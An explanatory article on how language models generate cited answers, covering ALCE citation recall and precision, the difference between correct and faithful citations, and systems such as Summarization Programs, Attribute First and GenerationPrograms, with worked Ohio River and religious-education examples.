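# Generating cited answers by writing and running a program of text operations

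## How language models cite sources and how a citation is judged

In attributed text generation, a language model writes text in which each statement cites a source that a reader can check. Search assistants do this, as do "deep research" products that browse the web and return a long report. Few readers open every source, so much of their trust in the answer depends on whether the citations are correct.

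Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *GenerationPrograms*, use the question of where the Ohio River starts and finishes as one of their examples. Suppose a search on it returns three numbered source sentences. (S3 and S17 are shortened versions of theirs; S21 and the answer below are inventions for illustration.)

- S3: The Ohio starts in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, where the Allegheny and Monongahela rivers meet, and ends in Cairo, Illinois, where it flows into the Mississippi.
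- S17: The Ohio runs 981 miles and is the largest tributary of the Mississippi.
- S21: Louisville, Kentucky, stands on the Ohio.

A model with these sentences in front of it writes a four-sentence answer and adds source labels as it goes:

| Claim in the answer | Source cited |
|---|---|
| The Ohio River begins in Pittsburgh, where the Allegheny and Monongahela meet. | S3 |
| The river is 981 miles long. | none |
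| The river ends in Cairo, Illinois. | S21 |
| The river passes Louisville and is the Mississippi's largest tributary. | S17, S21 |

All four claims are true and the source sentences support them, but the citations have two faults. The claim about length has no citation, although S17 gives the figure, and the claim about Cairo cites a sentence about Louisville. A reader who checked that sentence would conclude that the model had made the claim up. Wan and colleagues show both faults in the output of a real model.

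### Retrieval and two ways to cite

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system uses the question to search a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's prompt before the model writes its answer. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned in training, its "parametric memory", which can be wrong and goes out of date. Retrieval does not by itself produce citations, because a model can read five passages and write a fluent paragraph without indicating which passage each sentence came from. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, notes that developers have to add a mechanism for citing sources.

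Language models usually use direct citation, writing the answer and its citation markers together in one pass, as in the Ohio example. The other method is post-hoc attribution, in which the text is written first and the system then looks for sources that fit it. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the model answers from memory, the system joins the question and answer into a search query, and the highest-scoring passage that contains the answer becomes the citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) adds a variant in which the model reads retrieved documents but writes without citation markers, and a separate second search supplies the citations.

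Among the approaches in the survey that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve them before the model writes and 18% retrieve them after it has finished. Most of the rest use documents that the user supplies.

### ALCE, the standard form of direct citation

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) established the form of direct citation that later work uses as a baseline. Its benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), takes 1,000 questions from each of three collections. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions whose answers must cover several readings, QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists, and ELI5 has how-and-why questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The documents are split into 100-word passages, which are short enough for a person to check.

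The basic method is a prompt containing the top few passages (five in most of the ChatGPT runs), two worked examples and an instruction. The model must answer using only the supplied search results and cite a source for every factual claim. It must cite one to three passages per sentence, and no more than necessary when several support the sentence. This prompt did about as well as the more elaborate schemes Gao and colleagues tried, including one that let the model run searches while writing its answer.

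With the ChatGPT of early 2023, the citations fully supported 73.6% of statements on ASQA and 51.1% on ELI5. Gao and colleagues also tried adding citations afterward. The model answered from memory, and a retriever attached to each statement the closest of 100 passages. Support fell to 26.7% on ASQA and 15.5% on ELI5. On ELI5, the model covered more of the reference answer from memory than with passages in the prompt, so worse answers don't explain the drop. But it often wrote true statements that resembled no retrieved passage, which left the retriever with nothing suitable to attach.

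Those scores and the models that produced them are now outdated, but ALCE's prompt and scoring rules are still in use. Schreieder and colleagues counted 19 evaluation frameworks in their survey, and only ALCE and G-Eval, a method for having a language model grade text, had been used in more than one study. Two years after ALCE, Wan and colleagues ran its prompt almost word for word on GPT-4o as the baseline for their own system.

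### Recall, precision and F1

The scoring is based on entailment. A source entails a claim when a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim. For example, S3 entails that the Ohio begins in Pittsburgh, but S21 does not entail that it ends in Cairo, even though that is true.

Citation recall measures how fully the citations support the claims. For each claim, the scorer joins all the cited texts into one. The claim scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the joined text entails it, and 0 otherwise.

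*Citation recall = claims that score 1 ÷ all claims*

Citation precision is calculated by scoring each citation separately. A citation scores 1 if its claim scored 1 for recall and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it does not entail the claim on its own and the claim's other citations entail the claim without it.

*Citation precision = citations that score 1 ÷ all citations*

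Gao and colleagues report the two numbers separately. Later papers, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine them into F1, their harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low.

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

In the Ohio answer, the claim about Pittsburgh scores 1. The claim about length scores 0 because it has no citation, and the claim about Cairo scores 0 because S21 does not entail it. The claim about Louisville and the Mississippi scores 1 because S17 and S21 together entail it. Recall is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

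Of the four citations, S3 scores 1 and the S21 attached to Cairo scores 0. S17 and S21 support the last claim only when taken together, so each scores 1. Precision is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6. The missing citation lowered recall but not precision, so a model can get high precision by citing only when the match is obvious.

Gao and colleagues chose not to require the smallest possible set of citations, because human writers often cite more than one source for an important claim. If two sources each entail a claim fully, both count. However, the rule can penalise a citation that gives only partial support. Suppose the claim about Louisville and the Mississippi also cited S3, which establishes that the Ohio flows into the Mississippi. S3 does not entail the claim alone, and the other two sources together support it fully without S3, so S3 scores 0 and precision drops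 to 3/5. A person would probably call that citation helpful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and attribute it to the lack of any model that could reliably recognise partial support.

A system can score highly on both citation recall and citation precision by copying its sources. When Gao and colleagues used the top retrieved passage as the answer and cited that same passage, recall and precision on ASQA were each 99.4%. Using only the passage's first two sentences gave 98.7%. However, the share of expected short answers that the text contained fell to 18.9%, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness, and the citation scores of any system that stays close to its sources' wording should be read alongside its correctness.

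### Who decides what a source entails

The standard for human evaluation of citations is AIS, short for "attributable to identified sources". Bohnet and colleagues asked raters whether they could understand everything in the response and whether the source fully supported it. A response counts as attributable if most raters answer yes to both questions. Raters don't have to judge whether the response is true, which would be much harder.

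AutoAIS replaces the raters with a classifier that returns 1 if a source text entails a claim and 0 if not. Bohnet and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both use TRUE, a language model with 11 billion parameters that its developers trained further on pairs of texts labeled for entailment. ALCE uses TRUE for every yes-or-no judgment in its formulas.

To test TRUE, Gao and colleagues paid people to judge a sample of answers by the same rules. TRUE agreed with them on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions. The annotators accepted about a third of the citations that TRUE marked as irrelevant, mostly because TRUE has trouble with partial support. TRUE also cannot process long documents, so Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge entailment for their longer sources. On 50 examples, half of them positive, GPT-4o agreed with human evaluators 78.1% of the time, compared with the 50%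 expected from guessing.

The classifier's individual mistakes largely cancel in an average. For ChatGPT on ASQA, recall was 75.3% when measured automatically and 74.7% when judged by people. The mistakes cancel less well when the classifier has helped to choose the answer. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic recall, which raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6. Some researchers prefer not to rely on such a classifier. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), for example, scores systems against human labels of which sentences support an answer.

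### Supporting a claim and being used for it

All of these measures, human or automatic, compare a claim with a source. They don't measure how the model produced the claim. The fact that the Ohio begins in Pittsburgh probably appears many times in any large model's training data. The model could have written that sentence from memory and added S3 because S3 happened to agree, and the answer would look the same.

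Wallat and colleagues therefore separate two properties that earlier papers had often run together. A citation is correct if the source supports the claim. It is faithful if three conditions hold:

1. the source is among the documents that the system retrieved for the model;
2. the source supports the claim;
3. the source causally affected what the model wrote.

Faithful citations are thus a subset of correct ones. Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for answering from memory and then attaching a source that agrees. In their example, a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and has two documents available, one that gives this fact and one that praises Berlin's night-life. Citing the first is faithful if the model took the answer from it, and post-rationalized if the model answered from memory and then found a source that agreed. Citing the second because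 it contains the word "Berlin" is post-rationalized and also wrong. An entailment check would detect only this last case.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. Corroborative attribution finds sources that agree with a statement, regardless of which model produced it. Contributive attribution finds sources that influenced the model to produce the statement. The paper defines contributive attribution for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source.

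*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to sources in the prompt, where the comparison takes far less computation. If a sentence in the prompt led the model to make a statement, deleting that sentence should make the statement noticeably less probable.

The two pairs of terms correspond only partly. Corroborative attribution corresponds to correct citation, but a faithful citation must be both corroborative and contributive. A contributive source need not support the claim. Suppose the model misread S17 and wrote that the Ohio is 981 kilometres long. No source sentence corroborates that, so a search for support would find nothing. A contributive method would point to S17, which a reader could check to find the mistake.

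An answer can therefore reach an F1 of 1 even if the model used none of the sources it cites. Wallat and colleagues argue that after-the-fact citation is unfaithful by design, because the search for sources plays no part in writing the answer. Direct citation may be faithful but is not guaranteed to be. In their tests of one model trained to cite, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

Wan and colleagues propose that the model write a short program instead of the answer itself. The program's steps shorten, rephrase or merge numbered source sentences. Running it produces the answer, and each sentence in the answer cites the source sentences used to produce it.

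## Two earlier systems: trees of text operations, and choosing passages before writing

Two earlier systems each had part of this idea. *Summarization Programs* (Saha, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a model to describe each sentence of a summary as a series of operations on sentences from an article, and running those operations produced the summary. Saha and colleagues wanted to make summaries explainable and did not score citations. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) was designed for readers who check citations. Its model picked out passages before writing, so that the passages could serve as citations.

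### Summaries as edited source sentences

The operations go back to research on how professionals write summaries. *Cut and Paste Based Text Summarization* (Jing and McKeown, 2000) compared 30 articles with summaries by professional writers and found that the writers almost always reused text from the article. It listed six kinds of edit: cutting phrases from a sentence, combining sentences, changing the syntax, paraphrasing, making a phrase more general or more specific, and reordering. For example, from one article's long sentence about the V-chip, the summary writer kept the main statement, that the device would let parents block television programs, and cut the opening clause about when it would arrive.

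Jing and McKeown automatically analyzed 300 human-written abstracts and found that 19% of the sentences were new writing rather than edited text. They did not claim that people actually compose summaries by cutting and pasting.

Saha and colleagues reduced the list to three operations and gave each one to a separate language model, or "module". Compression shortens a sentence, paraphrase rewords a sentence, and fusion merges two sentences into one. For compression and fusion, the team further trained copies of BART, a small language model by today's standards, on examples of each task. The paraphrase module is a ready-made model.

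In this system, a program is an ordered list of trees, one for each sentence of the summary. The leaves of a tree are source sentences, the internal nodes are sentences that a module produced, and the root is the finished summary sentence. Each module takes at most two inputs, so the trees are binary. A tree can be written on one line. For example, `compression(fusion(S3, S17))` means "fuse S3 and S17, then compress the result". A tree with no operations is a source sentence copied unchanged.

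### Finding the program behind a human summary

To train a model to write such programs, Saha and colleagues needed articles paired with programs, but no such collection existed. They had news articles with human-written summaries. Their method, SP-Search, takes an article and one sentence of its summary and searches for a tree whose root is as close as possible to that sentence.

SP-Search measures closeness with ROUGE, a family of scores for the overlap between a text and a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. All three run from 0 to 100.

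The search works as follows:

1. Rank the article's sentences by their ROUGE-1 overlap with the summary and keep the top four.
2. List the possible operations on those four: compress each one, paraphrase each one, and fuse each pair.
3. Score each operation before running it, using the formula below, and keep the best 20.
4. Run those operations. Each module produces five candidate sentences, and the search keeps the one with the highest ROUGE-L against the target sentence.
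5. Drop any result that scores no higher than its own inputs. For the others, list the new operations that they make possible, including fusions with sentences produced earlier, and go back to step 3.
6. Stop when the trees are two operations high. The best-scoring sentence becomes the root, and the search traces its inputs back to the source sentences to recover the tree.

*Score of an operation = the highest ROUGE-L, against the target sentence, of any of its inputs*

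This is a "best-first" search because it prioritizes the operations whose inputs already look most like the target. Further rules keep the search small, such as never compressing a sentence twice and using each source sentence at most once per tree. With these limits, a search took just under 30 seconds per article on one graphics card.

Suppose S3 and S17, the sentences about the Ohio River, came from one article, and a human summary of it included the sentence "The Ohio runs 981 miles from Pittsburgh to Cairo, Illinois." The search might go like this (the module outputs are inventions for illustration):

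| Sentence | Origin | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (where the river starts and ends) | source | 29 |
| S17 (its length and rank as a tributary) | source | 43 |
| The Ohio runs 981 miles from Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, to Cairo, Illinois, where it flows into the Mississippi. | fusion of S3 and S17 | 74 |
| The Ohio runs 981 miles from Pittsburgh to Cairo. | compression of the fused sentence | 95 |

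Each step scores higher than the one before, as step 5 requires, and the resulting program is `compression(fusion(S3, S17))`.

Saha and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories with short summaries. Its summaries scored 40.1 on ROUGE-2, compared with 20.0 for the same source sentences left unedited and 15.2 for randomly assembled programs. Removing fusion lowered the score the most, to 31.3. A few simple edits can therefore bring source sentences much closer to a human summary, at least when the search can compare every step with the summary it is trying to match.

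Higher overlap does not always mean a better program, though. Allowing trees three operations high raised ROUGE-2 to 43.8, but the researchers inspected the results and found that the gain came mostly from poor fusions of unrelated sentences.

Two people with expertise in language processing also checked 107 module outputs from 20 programs. Compression never added content that its input didn't support, while paraphrase did so in 4% of cases and fusion in about 20%. If a system treats a module's inputs as its citations, roughly one fused sentence in five would therefore cite sources that don't fully support it. The record of the run, or trace, at least shows where such an error was introduced. In one example, a summary wrongly includes the words "on Monday", and the tree shows which step added them.

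### Training a model to write the program

Saha and colleagues ran SP-Search on the whole CNN/DailyMail training set and used the results to train BART as a planner, the model that writes the program. The planner takes numbered sentences from an article and outputs a line of module names, sentence labels and brackets. In one version, a separate model first selects the important sentences and passes only those to the planner. In the other, the planner takes the whole article, selects the sentences itself and writes the program.

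At this stage there is no human summary to compare with. The planner generates up to ten programs, and the system runs the first one that has balanced brackets, no unknown symbols and the right number of inputs for each module. For fewer than 1% of articles, none of the programs was valid, and the system copied sentences from the article instead.

The summaries were worse than those of ordinary models. The two planners scored 16.4 and 16.0 on ROUGE-2 on the test set, while BART and PEGASUS, which write a summary in one pass, scored 21.3 and 21.6. The one-pass models also scored two to three points higher on an automatic measure of factual accuracy. The ROUGE-2 gap was wider on XSum, a collection whose one-sentence summaries differ more from the article's wording. There, the planner that read the whole article scored 12.2, compared with 22.3 for BART and 24.6 for PEGASUS.

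The sentences that a model picked for the first planner scored 20.7 when copied out unedited, higher than the planner's own summaries, so running a program on them reduced the overlap with human summaries. The modules can't be the whole explanation, since SP-Search scored about 40 with the same ones. Much of the loss must come from choosing the wrong operations or the wrong sentences to combine. Saha and colleagues also point out that the planners learned to imitate SP-Search's summaries, which only approximated the human ones.

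### Could people predict the program?

The summaries were of lower quality, but the programs were supposed to make the model easier to understand. Saha and colleagues tested this by asking three participants to predict the model's programs. The participants received 31 articles with the model's summaries and wrote the program they thought had produced each summary. They then studied ten other articles with the model's actual programs and repeated the task on the original 31.

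The researchers ran each participant's program through the modules and measured how closely the output matched the model's summary. They compared outputs rather than programs because two different programs can produce nearly the same text. The average ROUGE-2 score rose from 62.8 before participants had seen any real programs to 66.8 afterward. The score improved in 61% of cases and fell in 10%.

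This is weak evidence, because all three participants were authors of the paper and did the same examples twice, so practice could account for some of the gain. ROUGE-L rose only from 71.6 to 72.4. The high initial scores are perhaps more informative, since they suggest that a person who has the article and the summary can already make a good guess at how this kind of system produced the summary.

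Some programs also used more steps than necessary to produce a sentence, and fusion sometimes used only one of its two inputs. Saha and colleagues treat the fusion fault as a summarization error, but it would also be a citation error, because the trace would list a source sentence that contributed nothing. Each tree was independent of the others, so neighboring sentences could repeat each other or fail to connect.

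The largest practical obstacle was the training data. The planner could learn only from programs that SP-Search had found, and SP-Search needed a human-written text as its target. Extending the method to a new task, or adding a module, would require running the search again and retraining the planner. The modules also accepted only sentences as input, so the planner could choose to fuse S3 and S17 but could not specify which facts to keep.

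### Choosing the passages first

Systems that cite directly, such as ALCE, usually cite a whole document or paragraph, so a reader who wants to check one sentence has to search all of it. Slobodkin and colleagues wanted each sentence to come with the shortest pieces of source text that fully support it. These pieces, called spans, can be parts of sentences.

Their system divides the writing into three steps:

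1. **Content selection.** The model reads the documents and copies out the spans that matter for the summary or the question. The system finds each span in the source by matching the text, and discards any span that it can't find.
2. **Sentence planning.** The model sorts the spans into ordered groups, one group for each sentence of the answer.
3. **Sentence-by-sentence writing.** For each group, the system calls the model again, with that group's spans highlighted in the source text and the answer so far included in the prompt. The model must write the next sentence so that it covers all of the highlighted spans and nothing else.

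The prompts include a worked example that answers a question about the color of the carpet at the Oscars and why it wasn't red. Four of the selected spans are "reimagine the carpet color", "so the talent could better transition from daytime arrivals to the evening", "The celebrated carpet at the Oscars" and "will be a 'champagne' color this year". They are grouped together and used to write a sentence saying that the carpet was champagne this year to ease the move from day to evening. The system keeps track of which group it supplied for each sentence, so it can cite those four spans without searching for them afterward or having the model add citation markers.

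Choosing passages before writing makes it more likely that the cited text shaped the sentence, but details can still come from elsewhere. The prompt also contains the text around the highlighted spans and the earlier sentences of the answer, and the model can use what it learned in training. Slobodkin and colleagues did not test for influence by removing a span and checking whether the sentence changed.

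Including the earlier sentences helps the writing. The researchers had the model write 113 sentences again without that context, and about 30% were better connected to the rest of the text when the model had the context. In one pair, about the Ohio River, the model without context gave the river's length twice in two sentences. Independent trees in Summarization Programs caused the same kind of repetition.

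The team also tried a shortcut that combines the second and third steps. In a single call, the model lists the spans it is merging into each sentence and then writes the full answer. This version is closer to direct citation because the citations depend on the model's own list and the model sees all the selected spans throughout. The team chose this version for its human study.

### Shorter citations and faster checking

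Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method on two tasks: summarizing several news articles on one event (65 test cases) and writing long answers to questions from retrieved documents (45 test cases). They used Google's Gemini Pro, as of December 2023, for both their method and the ALCE baseline. Lengths here are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Task | Method | Tokens cited per sentence | Sentences supported (AutoAIS) | Sentences with no citation | ROUGE-L |
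|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ALCE | 844 | 88.7% | 3.4% | 20.3 |
| Summaries | Three separate steps | 93 | 79.5% | 0% | 16.7 |
| Summaries | Planning and writing combined | 75 | 72.8% | 1.5% | 19.5 |
| Answers | ALCE | 2,153 | 49.8% | 26.9% | 35.2 |
| Answers | Three separate steps | 65 | 78.7% | 0% | 35.8 |
| Answers | Planning and writing combined | 48 | 89.3% | 0% | 38.6 |

The combined version's citations were about 11 times shorter than ALCE's for summaries and 45 times shorter for answers, partly because ALCE cited whole documents. The combined version largely maintained text quality. With separate steps, ROUGE-L fell for summaries but not for answers.

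Citation accuracy fell for summaries and seemed to rise a great deal for answers. But the AutoAIS score for ALCE's answers is probably too low, because TRUE, the classifier it relies on, cannot process long documents.

The human study is more informative. It used six annotators recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, after a paid qualification round. They read texts from ALCE and from the combined version and judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence. The average time per check fell from 47 seconds with ALCE to 22 seconds with the combined version for summaries (a 53% saving), and from 59 to 35 seconds for answers (41%).

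For answers, the annotators judged 94.4% of sentences fully supported, compared with 87.6% for ALCE, a much smaller lead than the automatic scores suggest. ALCE's figure probably leaves out its many uncited sentences, so the real difference may be larger. For summaries, they judged 79.9% of sentences fully supported, compared with 89.3% for ALCE. Readers of those summaries could check a sentence in half the time, but about twice as many sentences failed the check. Agreement among the annotators was only fair (a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences in these percentages don't mean much. Both systems had similar ratings for fluency, and ALCE's answers rated slightly higher for helpfulness, 4.7 out of 5 against 4.5.

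Slobodkin and colleagues looked at 109 sentences the annotators marked as unsupported. About 42% had partial support, and the missing detail was usually in the same source sentence as the cited span or in the one next to it. They argue that this does little harm because a reader can look at the surrounding text. That is reasonable, but short citations are supposed to save readers the time this takes.

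The study compared short citations with long ones, so it can't show whether choosing passages first helped. In another experiment, which comes closer to testing this, the team had Gemini write its text without citations and then searched the same documents for supporting paragraphs. These citations averaged 138 tokens for summaries and 149 for answers, and AutoAIS found support for 67.8% of summary sentences and 50.2% of answer sentences. Both versions of the new method did better on both tasks, and by a wide margin on answers.

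This method takes more computation than ALCE. For a summary, selecting the passages took 33 seconds and planning and writing together took another 17, compared with 9 seconds for ALCE. For an answer, the totals were about 10 seconds for this method and 7 for ALCE.

### What a short span can leave out

A span can support a sentence's wording without making clear whom the sentence is about. In one partly supported example, the summary names Obama, but the cited span mentions only "the president".

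In *LAQuer*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They ran Attribute First on the same two tasks, split its output into single facts, and checked each fact against the citations for its sentence. AutoAIS found support for 80.3% of the facts in summaries and 88.0% of those in answers. When the researchers rewrote each fact to make sense on its own, for instance by changing "his views on presidential power" to "Brett Kavanaugh's views on presidential power", support fell to 58.0% in summaries and 83.9% in answers.

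When the researchers judged the rewritten facts themselves, in a sample of 20 examples for each task, the figures were 54.3% and 53.6%. Samples this small leave a wide margin of error, especially for answers, where the automatic and human results are far apart. But in a matching sample of text written without citations, the full source documents supported more than 90% of the rewritten facts. This suggests that the missing information is usually in the sources but left out of the short spans.

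Citing whole sentences would recover some of it. When Slobodkin and colleagues expanded each span to the full sentence around it, support in Gemini's summaries rose by only one or two points. It rose much more, from 64.4% to 80.1%, for a smaller model they had trained for the task, because that model tended to pick overly short fragments. This only partly solves the problem, because even a full sentence can begin with "he" and not say who that is.

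Attribute First also follows a fixed routine of selecting, grouping and merging, whatever the question, and it has no separate operations for shortening a sentence, rewording it or quoting it exactly. The trees that SP-Search found for news summaries were far more varied, with about 20 shapes, none of which made up more than 8% of the total. Wan and colleagues criticize Attribute First for its rigidity, but they describe it as a single fusion of two sentences, which is a little unfair because the Oscars example merges four spans. Their alternative brings back the freely composed trees of Summarization Programs without the search and the training. A prompted model writes the program, with instructions in plain English for each module.

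## GenerationPrograms: how the program produces the citations

GenerationPrograms answers a question in two stages. A planner reads the question and a numbered list of source sentences, then writes a program. The system runs the program, calling a language model once for each operation, and the results become the sentences of the answer. In their main experiments, Wan and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with one prompt for the planner and a separate prompt for each operation.

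### What the planner has to work with

Before the planner starts, the system retrieves documents for the question, splits them into sentences and numbers them. The sentences total about 1,000 tokens per question for ASQA, the ambiguous factual questions from ALCE, and about 9,100 for LFQA, a set of 45 questions that need long answers. The program selects from these sentences and has no operation for finding more, so if none of them gives the length of the Ohio River, it can't cite a source for that fact.

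The system can shorten the list of documents before planning. For ASQA, GPT-4o judges whether each document is relevant to the question, and the system drops those that aren't. The system can also replace each document with a summary focused on the question. An extractive summary copies sentences unchanged, so the program still works on sentences from the source. An abstractive summary is new text written by a model. A program that uses one can still cite the right document, but the sentences it edits don't appear in any source, and the program doesn't record how the model produced them.

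### One tree for each sentence

Formally, a program is a set of trees like those of Summarization Programs, one for each sentence of the answer, with source sentences as leaves, modules as edges and the finished sentence as the root. There are two additions: fusion can take any number of sentences, and any call can include an instruction in plain English. Four rules are enough to describe how a tree produces both a sentence and its citations:

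*text(S) = the source sentence S*

*text(module(x₁, …, xₖ)) = the module's output for text(x₁), …, text(xₖ)*

*cites(S) = {S}*

*cites(module(x₁, …, xₖ)) = cites(x₁) ∪ … ∪ cites(xₖ)*

The symbol ∪ means the union of the sets. For example, `compression(fusion(S3, S17))` produces a sentence that cites S3 and S17. The last two rules don't use the language model. The system follows the tree down to its leaves and lists the source sentences there. It can cite documents instead of sentences by looking up which document each leaf came from.

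### The planner's prompt and the modules

The planner's prompt begins much like ALCE's, with a request for an accurate, engaging and concise answer. But the planner must return a bulleted list of Python function calls that would produce the answer, with one bullet for each sentence. A call's argument can be a sentence label or another call. The worked examples in the prompt are programs, whereas ALCE's are questions with finished answers.

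Wan and colleagues keep paraphrase, compression and fusion from Summarization Programs and describe a fourth operation, extraction, which preserves the source's wording. The planner's prompt defines functions for only the original three, and the paper's statistics on module use cover only those. The fusion module is prompted to combine what the sentences share and keep everything that differs.

Each module is a prompted model that receives the sentences named in the call and any instruction. Its prompt does not include the question, the rest of the document or the other sentences of the answer. This makes it possible to tell exactly which source text a module had, but it also prevents the module from adjusting a sentence to fit the one before it.

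The optional instruction lets the planner specify which facts to keep. In a program for the Ohio question, the planner uses S3 twice, first in `compression(S3, instruction="Focus on the starting point of the Ohio River.")` and then in a fusion with S17 to describe the river's length and endpoint. Without the instructions, a reader would see S3 cited twice and have to work out which part mattered each time. When several news reports cover the same event, the planner can also instruct fusion to highlight where they agree or differ.

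Modules don't always follow these instructions closely. The fused sentence about the Ohio's length and endpoint also includes its starting point, the direction it flows, the regions it borders and its rank among the Mississippi's tributaries. The fusion prompt's general rule to keep all differences probably overrode the planner's narrower instruction.

Before running a program, the system uses Python's syntax-tree parser to break each line into function names and arguments. It then checks that every function is on a fixed list and that its arguments are valid, so the planner can't make the system run arbitrary code. GPT-4o wrote one invalid program for ASQA's 948 questions and one for LFQA's 45. One call lacked an argument, and the other lacked a closing parenthesis, probably because the output reached its length limit.

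A developer can add an operation by writing a new module and describing it in the planner's prompt, without retraining the planner.

### A program for a question about religious education

One of the paper's examples answers the question "Should religious education be taught in public schools?" One retrieved sentence, S6, suggests that students examine the correlation between religion in school and the advancement of the sciences. Another, S7, gives the example of researching how calculus and trigonometry came into practice with the advancement of Islam.

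The planner combines them with this call, shortened here:

`fusion(S6, S7, instruction="Combine these sentences to highlight the historical connection…")`

The parser extracts the function name, the two labels and the instruction. The system looks up S6 and S7 and puts their text and the instruction into the fusion prompt. The module returns one sentence, in which students examine the correlation "for instance, by researching" the history of those branches of mathematics. The system then adds the citation markers 6 and 7, because S6 and S7 are the leaves of the tree.

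The full program has four lines:

| Program line, without its instruction | Finished sentence, shortened | Sources cited |
|---|---|---|
| `paraphrase(S4)` | Texts from various religions can enhance learning by giving context for how societies develop. | S4 |
| `fusion(S6, S7)` | Students may examine how religion relates to the sciences, for instance through the history of calculus and Islam. | S6, S7 |
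| `compression(S12)` | Teachers can incorporate religion by examining different cultures and their perspectives. | S12 |
| `fusion(S15, S16)` | Students who explore cultures and the causes of conflicts are more likely to show empathy, think critically and brainstorm solutions. | S15, S16 |

For the same question, direct citation with ALCE's prompt attached 20 source numbers (4 through 23) to a single sentence, although the prompt allows at most three. The program's citations are much easier to check, and checking them reveals two problems.

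The first sentence changes the meaning of S4. According to S4, religious texts can help students learn *when* teachers share them in context. In the answer, the texts help *by providing* context, so a condition has become an explanation. Neither source cited in the last sentence supports its claim that students who explore cultures are more likely to brainstorm viable solutions. S15 supports the parts about empathy and critical thinking, and S16 only advises teachers to help students apply those skills to problems that require brainstorming.

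The answer is also one-sided, since all four sentences are about the benefits of bringing religion into the classroom. The directly cited answer went on to discuss Supreme Court rulings that public schools must remain secular, citing other sentences from the same retrieved material. The planner chose none of those sentences, so a reader who checked every citation in its answer would not learn that they existed.

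### What the trace guarantees

Every sentence in the answer has at least one citation, because each line of the program is a function call and every chain of arguments must end in a source sentence. Each citation also points to a real source sentence, because the system has to look up the text before it can run the module. In direct citation, by contrast, a model can leave a sentence uncited or write a number that matches no source.

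The trace also records exactly which source sentences each module received. Asking a model to name its sources afterward is much less reliable. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) defines a set of sentences as "verifiable provenance" if the same model gives an equivalent answer when it reads only those sentences. In the paper's experiments, when models were asked to list the sentences behind an answer, GPT-4o's lists passed this test in 74% of cases and Gemini 2 Flash's in 53%. A module's inputs should pass almost automatically, because the module had no other source text, so running it again with the same inputs and instruction should give much the same sentence.

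However, an exact list of inputs does not guarantee that the output follows from them. The trace for the last sentence about religious education correctly lists S15 and S16, but the claim about brainstorming is still unsupported. The list also doesn't cover everything that could shape a sentence, since facts from a model's memory can enter through the planner's instruction or the module itself.

The guarantee is weaker when GenerationPrograms adds citations to an existing text. The planner receives the text and writes a program that could have produced it, and the sentences at the program's leaves become the citations. The Ohio program above is an example. Its trace records exactly how the system made a new version of the answer. The original answer came from elsewhere, so although the citations may well be correct, the trace can't establish that the cited sentences influenced it.

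### From one step to the sources

A module's output has local support if the module's inputs entail it. If every step in a tree has local support, the source sentences together entail the finished sentence. For example, if S3 and S17 together entail a fused sentence, and the fused sentence entails a compressed version, then S3 and S17 together entail the compressed version.

This property, called transitivity, means that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. According to *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021), some logic-based systems for judging entailment have this rule built in. Transitivity is useful here because it lets a checker compare each output with a few sentences instead of a whole document.

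In practice, the rule is less reliable. Human raters and classifiers often accept a claim if a typical reader would infer that it is very probably true, which is a looser standard than strict entailment. Several inferences can each pass that test and still lead to a claim that the original sources don't support. Language models also judge inconsistently. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a model that answered yes to two questions that together imply that a sparrow has feet, then answered no when asked whether it does. A model could similarly approve every step in a tree but reject the finished sentence when comparing it directly with the sources.

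Errors can also accumulate. AutoAIS judged that inputs entailed between 83% and 96% of outputs in Wan and colleagues' tests, depending on the module and the dataset. Take 90% as a round figure and assume that errors are independent:

*Chance that every step has local support = 0.9 ^ number of steps*

Two nested steps give 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and three give about 73%. The figure depends on the number of calls in the tree, not its depth. `fusion(compression(S3), paraphrase(S17))` is two levels deep but contains three calls, so its figure is about 73%. Some sentences with a failed step will still be correct, because a later compression can happen to remove the unsupported detail. The programs for the Ohio and religious-education questions contain no nesting, so each of their sentences has only one step that can fail.

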